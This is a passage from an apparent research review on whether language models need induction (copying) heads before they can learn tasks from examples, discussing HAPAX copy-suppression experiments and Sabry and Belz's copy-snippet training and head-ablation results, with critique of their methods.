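HAPAX weakened copying but did not remove it. The remaining ability seems to come partly from previous-token heads, which also help with other tasks, such as joining pieces of words. When Şahin and colleagues copied the output of a layer containing such a head into an untrained model, the highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Heads can therefore have a slight tendency towards induction before any training for it.

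A stricter version also ignored the loss when a pair of tokens resembled an earlier pair, as "National" with a space before it resembles "National" without one. It reduced copying accuracy by 89 percent, but average accuracy on the standard abstractive prompts fell to 10.9 percent. This could mean that few-shot learning needs some copying, but the stricter rule ignored 52.5 percent of all tokens, which must have included many that had nothing to do with copying. The model trained this way also had the best scores of the three on translation (7.9 percent) and opposites (7.3 percent), which is hard to explain if copying is essential for such tasks.

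The runs also ended early, at step 19,900, soon after function vector heads appeared in Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models, so they can't show whether weak copying would limit a model later in training. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave similar results after 24,900 steps. On the standard abstractive prompts, the HAPAX model scored 25.2 percent and the ordinarily trained model scored 23.0 percent.

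### Training with extra copying

If induction heads are a step towards few-shot learning, then extra practice at copying might bring it on sooner. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They compared four kinds of training data:

- natural text only;
- natural text with forward-copy snippets, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens;
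- natural text with backward-copy snippets, in which the second 20 tokens came in reverse order;
- natural text with a random mixture of forward and backward snippets.

At the start of training, a snippet had a 50 percent chance of appearing before each natural text, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

Training on the extra snippets didn't reliably improve few-shot performance. On 19 simple tasks with ten examples each, the 1B model trained only on natural text averaged 20.0 percent, while the other three 1B models averaged between 14.7 and 15.2. At 0.5B, the model trained on the mixture scored slightly higher than the natural-text model, 10.4 against 9.6 percent, but the forward-snippet and backward-snippet models both scored lower.

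Sabry and Belz then zeroed the top induction heads in each finished model and compared the damage with that from zeroing random heads in the same layers. The figures are changes relative to each model's own intact score:

| Training data | 0.13B: induction | 0.13B: random | 0.5B: induction | 0.5B: random | 1B: induction | 1B: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% | +17.0% | −14.6% | −4.2% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
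| Forward copies | −4.9% | +7.3% | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| Backward copies | −5.3% | +5.3% | −8.3% | −1.2% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| Mixture | −19.2% | 0.0% | −12.5% | 0.0% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

At every model size, removing induction heads hurt the natural-text model most. Sabry and Belz infer that ordinary training makes a model depend on a few induction heads, while training with the snippets produces more heads that duplicate one another. They distinguish making a mechanism visible from making the model rely on it.

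The differences are less clear than they appear. At 0.5B, subtracting the effect of removing random heads reverses the order of natural text and forward copies, leaving falls of 10.4 points for natural text and 14.1 for forward copies. The 0.13B models scored at most 5.3 percent with all heads in place, so a 22.6 percent fall is only about 1.2 percentage points.

The selection rule is another problem. Sabry and Belz describe the removed heads as the top 2 percent in each layer, but their models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer, so the rule always removes exactly one per layer, or 30 in the 1B models. By their count, 12 of the 30 had a positive induction score in the natural-text model, but only 6 did in the forward-copy model. The natural-text model's performance may have dropped more simply because it lost more working induction heads.

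By that count, the snippets also did not strengthen induction at 1B, where the natural-text model had the earlier and higher peaks. Only the smaller models can therefore test whether stronger induction helps, and their few-shot scores are very low. The snippets also replaced some natural text and made every model worse at predicting ordinary text, which could have cancelled out a benefit. Ten of the 19 tasks involve choosing an item from a list in the query, so these results are better evidence about copying than about tasks such as opposites.

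### Whether copying has to come first

The checkpoints suggest that models first learn to copy and then develop function vectors, partly in the same heads. But when Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying during training, models still formed function vector heads and learned abstractive tasks at about the same time as usual. This experiment deserves more weight, since induction heads could appear first in ordinary models simply because they are easier to learn and so much text repeats itself.

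Models therefore probably don't need strong copying to learn tasks from examples when the answer has to come from outside the prompt, at least at 1 to 3 billion parameters. Function vectors also seem to form without a wave of strong induction heads, since only one head in the HAPAX model ever became a strong induction head. Sabry and Belz's results fit this conclusion but add little support, because extra copying could fail to help even if some copying were essential.

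A weaker form of Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture remains possible. The HAPAX model could still copy to some extent, and a modest amount of induction might be enough to start a function vector head. Researchers could test this by tracing the model's function vector heads back through its checkpoints. If most of them never had an above-average induction score, even the weaker form would be hard to defend.
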